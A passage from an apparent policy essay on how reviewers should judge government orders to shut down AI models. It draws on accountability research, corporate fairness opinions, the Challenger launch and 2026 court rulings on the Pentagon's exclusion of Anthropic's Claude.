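Officials would have less to fear from ordering a shutdown if reviewers judged how they decided instead of what happened next. They deserve that protection only if a careful-looking file indicates a careful decision, but officials can assemble such a file after making up their minds.

### What happens when people must explain themselves

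Psychologists have studied this question by giving people the same task but requiring some to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) and evaluating others only on the judgment's accuracy (outcome accountability).

Early results favoured process. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported experiments in which people judged the attitudes of strangers. People tended to judge better when they had to explain their method and worse when they had to answer only for accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no advice.

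Later work found that the benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) describes three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability consistently improved their judgment when they could weigh each clue separately, but this advantage did not carry over to tasks in which the meaning of one clue depended on another. Having to justify a method makes people more careful at step-by-step analysis but doesn't help them recognise whole patterns.

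An official judging an AI model may have to weigh some factors that add to the danger separately and others that depend on each other. Weak safeguards and a large number of users each add to the danger. But hacking skill may matter little in a model that needs a human at every step, and a great deal in one that can work alone for days. A reviewer who demands a reason for each factor will get more orderly paperwork, but not necessarily a better judgment of how the factors combine.

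Some studies found no benefit from process accountability, including *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. Process accountability can also make people follow rules too closely. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. An oversight body that must defend its procedure is more likely to make the first error, for example by continuing to use tests designed for last year's models.

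### A forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. In one experiment, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events between August 2014 and June 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers trained them in good forecasting habits and randomly assigned them to three groups.

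One group of forecasters was scored on accuracy, another on process, and a third on both, weighted equally. Half of the process score measured habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was.

The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

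| What the group answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.28 | 8.2 per cent |
| **Accuracy and process** | 0.30 | 9.9 per cent |
| **Process** | 0.33 | 10.6 per cent |

The process group made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive explanations, so a reviewer who ranked the groups by how convincing they sounded would have put it first. When readers did change their minds, they improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

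In all three groups, people who reported following the recommended practices more often were more accurate, so the practices themselves were not bad. But rewarding people for following them produced worse forecasts than rewarding people for being right. One likely explanation is that a habit is a weaker sign of care when people adopt it to raise their score than when they adopt it because it helps them.

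This result is weaker evidence against process review of shutdowns than it seems. The accuracy group received new scores about three times a month, on questions with definite answers. An oversight body may order only a few shutdowns a year and never learn which were needed, so it would get little of the feedback that helped the accuracy group improve. On the earlier questions, before that feedback had built up, individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate.

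Both kinds of accountability may also do little to improve shutdown decisions. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Stopping a famous company's model to prevent a rare disaster is politically charged, and its outcome depends heavily on chance.

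Most real accountability systems mix the two approaches, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In the tournament, the mixed group's forecasts were nearly as accurate as the accuracy group's, and its explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. An oversight body could use the same mix by publishing scores for the forecasts that testers can check and having reviewers examine the reasoning behind the rest.

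### Bought-in opinions

The directors in *Van Gorkom* lost partly because they had no valuation of their company. Other boards responded by buying fairness opinions, which are letters in which an investment bank states that the price in a deal is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. The bank often earns much of its fee only if the deal goes through, and it can call almost any price fair if its estimates are broad enough. In 1989, for example, the bankers advising Time, the magazine publisher, predicted that its shares would trade at between $208 and $402 in 1993, a range so wide that Chancellor Allen joked about it.

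Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song studied American mergers from 1994 to 2003. About 80 per cent of target companies had a fairness opinion, and it made no detectable difference to the deal. The 37 per cent of buyers that had one paid less on average, which suggests the advice was useful, but their share prices did about 2.3 percentage points worse than other buyers' when the deal was announced. Investors may have suspected that directors wanted the opinion because they expected a lawsuit.

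A court can catch a worthless opinion by investigating how the bank produced it. In 2011 the ambulance company Rural/Metro agreed to a sale on the advice of RBC, a Canadian bank. RBC also hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer, and it lowered its valuation shortly before the board voted, which made the offer look better. The directors could not have discovered this from the bank's opinion letter, but the Delaware Court of Chancery pieced it together from RBC's internal messages and ordered the bank to pay about $76 million.

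An AI company's board could buy a similar letter from a testing firm that hopes for more work. A reviewer should find out who paid the firm, whether its fee depended on the answer, and whether earlier drafts reached a different conclusion.

### Does close review slow agencies down?

Critics of strict judicial review say it also wastes time, because agencies spend years preparing for lawsuits, a problem American lawyers call "ossification". The best-known example comes from Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's 1990 history of the federal road safety agency. After losing important cases in the 1970s, the agency wrote fewer safety standards and relied more on recalls. Recalls required less analysis and courts were more willing to uphold them, but Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls did less for safety.

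Other evidence suggests that the problem is less common. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied federal rules from 1950 to 1990, mainly at the Interior Department, and found little sign that procedure had seriously reduced the number of rules or delayed them. These findings are compatible because most rules are routine and nobody sues over them. An order to withdraw a leading AI model would be much more like a disputed car safety standard than a routine rule.

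The recall story suggests that officials may respond to strict review by using whichever power judges examine least. In AI, that may be an informal request, like the one that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. If the company agrees, there is no order for a court to review. If judges demanded a long record for every formal stop, the government might issue fewer orders and make more informal requests.

### When there are only hours

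On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the advice. The company then faxed NASA a recommendation to launch, which did not mention that the engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

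A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger did not know about the engineers' objections and would probably have postponed the launch if they had. The discussion had lasted for hours, and adding a sentence about the disagreement to the fax recommending launch would have taken a minute. A short procedure can be valuable if it passes on the right information.

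Studies of surgical checklists have measured how much a quick procedure can achieve. In a trial at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, and a study of 101 hospitals there found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Yet the hospitals had reported very high compliance. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes may have affected the results. But the contrast fits a common worry that teams who want to use a checklist talk through each item, while others merely tick the boxes.

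A minimum process for an urgent stop might take an hour and produce one page. Someone who understands the technology and has no stake in the developer or its rivals would read the original test results instead of a summary. An official would call the developer, then write down the feared harm, its rough probability, why a milder measure would not work, who disagreed, and a date for reviewing the decision. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would not have met this standard because it gave no reasons, although officials had about a day to write some.

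If the official can't wait even an hour, they can act first and write the page that night. The page would still help a reviewer, because the official would have written it before anyone knew whether the stop was needed.

### Looking for the real motive

An official can follow every step and still act for a reason that isn't in the file. Judges will look for that reason only if the challenger has strong evidence of pretext.

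*Department of Commerce v New York* provides an example of such evidence. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department asked for better data to enforce voting rights. But Ross had begun exploring the question soon after taking office, months before that request. His staff had tried to get both the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department to request it, and Ross had personally contacted the Attorney General. When the Census Bureau offered another way to get the data, Justice Department officials declined to discuss it.

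Chief Justice John Roberts found that the evidence before Ross could have supported a decision to add the question, so Ross passed the ordinary test of whether reasons fit the evidence. Ross lost only because Roberts found the voting-rights reason contrived. A review limited to the official file might have missed the pretext, since most of the damaging evidence emerged after the lawsuit began.

Roberts accepted in the ruling that a court may not reject a decision merely because the official also had unstated reasons. So a minister who dislikes a developer can still stop its model if the minister also sincerely believes the model is dangerous.

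### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 two courts examined the motives behind the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon refused to buy Claude or let contractors use it in the department's systems, but this was not a shutdown, because other customers could keep using it. The Pentagon said it worried that Claude might refuse to work when the military needed it, which is the opposite of the usual reason for stopping an AI system.

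Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced on social media that he would exclude the company, and on 3 March he formally declared it a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts.

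One statute was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the 2018 Act, so the California court hearing the first case could not rule on them.

### The August ruling in California

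Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers Hegseth's designation and other actions by President Trump and Hegseth. They had ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

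Lin called the government's record "slim" and allowed additions to it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* adds that she barred the administration from enforcing the measures because it had punished the company for constitutionally protected speech. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

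The breadth of the orders supports her conclusion. If the Pentagon feared that Claude might fail during an operation, it had a reason to remove Claude from military systems, but that fear doesn't explain why a defence contractor shouldn't be able to use Claude for unrelated civilian work.

### The September ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was risky. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

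| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An adversary | Any person |
| **The government's evidence** | "Slim" | "Ample support" |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish protected speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The 2018 Act lists sabotage and malicious functions as supply-chain risks, along with acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's open restrictions could count even without a bad motive. He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

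The judges disagreed about retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument from the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only after it refused the new term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

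The timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it doesn't show that Hegseth chose such a severe response for security reasons alone. Katsas also had an easier act to explain, because he was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, not the wider bans.

### Deference on alternatives and notice

Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon had to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Judge Feldman had blocked the drilling moratorium partly because the Interior Department never considered a narrower measure. The D.C. Circuit was far more willing to accept simplicity as a reason for a broad measure. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the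 Range of Activities* (2026), the majority said national security assessments call for "more deference". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

The Act also requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay. Anthropic argued there was no such urgency. The court held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind.

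This reasoning makes the right to prior notice very hard to enforce. Hegseth had announced the exclusion publicly before he signed it, so he would have had to reverse himself to accept Anthropic's reply. An official is more likely to listen before committing to a decision. The majority's view has a practical basis, because an agency that has to start over will often reach the same result, as the Interior Department did with its second moratorium. But a later hearing is a poor remedy for an AI shutdown, which may end before anyone reconsiders it. Three months passed between the exclusion and Hegseth's refusal to reconsider it, while the government's June controls on Fable lasted 18 days.

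The Pentagon's reasons may also have changed with the later hearing. According to MLex, Anthropic complained that in the June decision the Pentagon played down its concern that the company could still alter Claude after delivering it, which had been central to the original decision. If Anthropic was right, the Pentagon had replaced a disputed reason with a safer one. A court applying *Chenery* strictly would ask which reason led Hegseth to act in March.

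A court might be stricter with an order that took a model away from the public. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and customers normally have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. Still, the majority's deference affected how it assessed the alternatives and the evidence, and a government that stopped a model on national security grounds would ask for the same deference.

### The dissent and the appeal

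Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and thought it required deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. She didn't decide the question of retaliation, so her dissent neither supports nor contradicts Lin on motive.

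On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

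### Signs that are harder to fake

Supporters of process review can reply that a reviewer need not rely on written reasons. An official can invent a reason without anyone else's involvement, but would find it harder to fake an independent expert's agreement, a colleague's objection or a probability recorded before the result was known.

Independent advisers are useful because they can contradict the official. When the Interior Department implied that its experts supported the drilling moratorium, five of them publicly disagreed. But fairness opinions show that an outside adviser may still have a reason to please the client, so the reviewer must check who chose and paid the adviser.

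A reviewer can also assess independence without understanding the technology. Hegseth set the Pentagon's policy on contract terms, gave Anthropic the ultimatum, decided that the company was a risk and then ruled on its request for reconsideration. He may still have been right about Claude, but a different official could have handled the reconsideration, and a refusal from that person would have been much better evidence that the danger was real.

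Recorded dissent could have saved *Challenger*, but its value depends on how often people object. Suppose that 20 per cent of an oversight body's decisions are bad, and that its engineers object to 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. The chance that a decision is bad, given an objection, is:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

If engineers learn that a recorded objection protects them from blame, they may object to 95 per cent of the bad decisions and 60 per cent of the good ones. An objection then means much less:

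0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28 per cent

The body can discourage vague objections made for self-protection by asking objectors to specify what they expect to go wrong and how likely it is. It must also protect objectors from retaliation, because a file without dissent may only mean that everyone was afraid of the boss.

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) make a well-developed case for stating probabilities. They argue that agencies are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats, and respond with symbolic reforms instead of real ones. They recommend measuring the accuracy of forecasts, partly to separate judgments of probability from judgments of value. In a shutdown decision, this would mean judging how likely a model is to cause harm separately from how much risk the public should accept.

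Officials can manipulate these scores too. Suppose a regulator makes ten difficult forecasts, answers 50 per cent each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The regulator then adds 40 easy forecasts, giving a 5 per cent chance to things that never happen. The average improves to about 0.05 although the regulator is no better at the difficult questions:

(10 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.0025) / 50 = 0.052

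Someone outside the body should therefore choose the questions. An official can also decide to stop a model and then write down whatever probability justifies it. If a stop is justified when the probability is above 2 per cent, and nearly all of a body's estimates fall between 2 and 3 per cent, a reviewer should suspect that officials made the decisions before the estimates. This pattern would show only in a fairly long record.

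A hostile official can also misuse a sound risk estimate. Suppose independent testers find a 5 per cent risk in a critic's model, and the minister stops it while leaving an ally's equally risky model on the market. Nobody on the minister's staff objects. A reviewer would detect the problem only by having the same testers examine both models and comparing how the minister responded to each result.
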